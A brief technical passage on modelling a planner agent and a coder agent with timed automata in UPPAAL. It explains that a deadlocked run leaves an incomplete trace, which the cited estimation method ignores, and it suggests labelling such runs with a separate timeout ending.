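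None of these models has clocks, and each describes a single stream of behaviour, so none can represent a planner and a coder that wait for each other. They could supply the weights for one agent's automaton in UPPAAL. However, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* assumes that every run eventually ends in success or failure, and treats a trace that breaks off as incomplete. A deadlocked run produces such a trace, so the deadlock adds nothing to the estimated chance of failure. Before fitting a model, the engineer should give these runs a separate ending, such as "no progress for 300 seconds".
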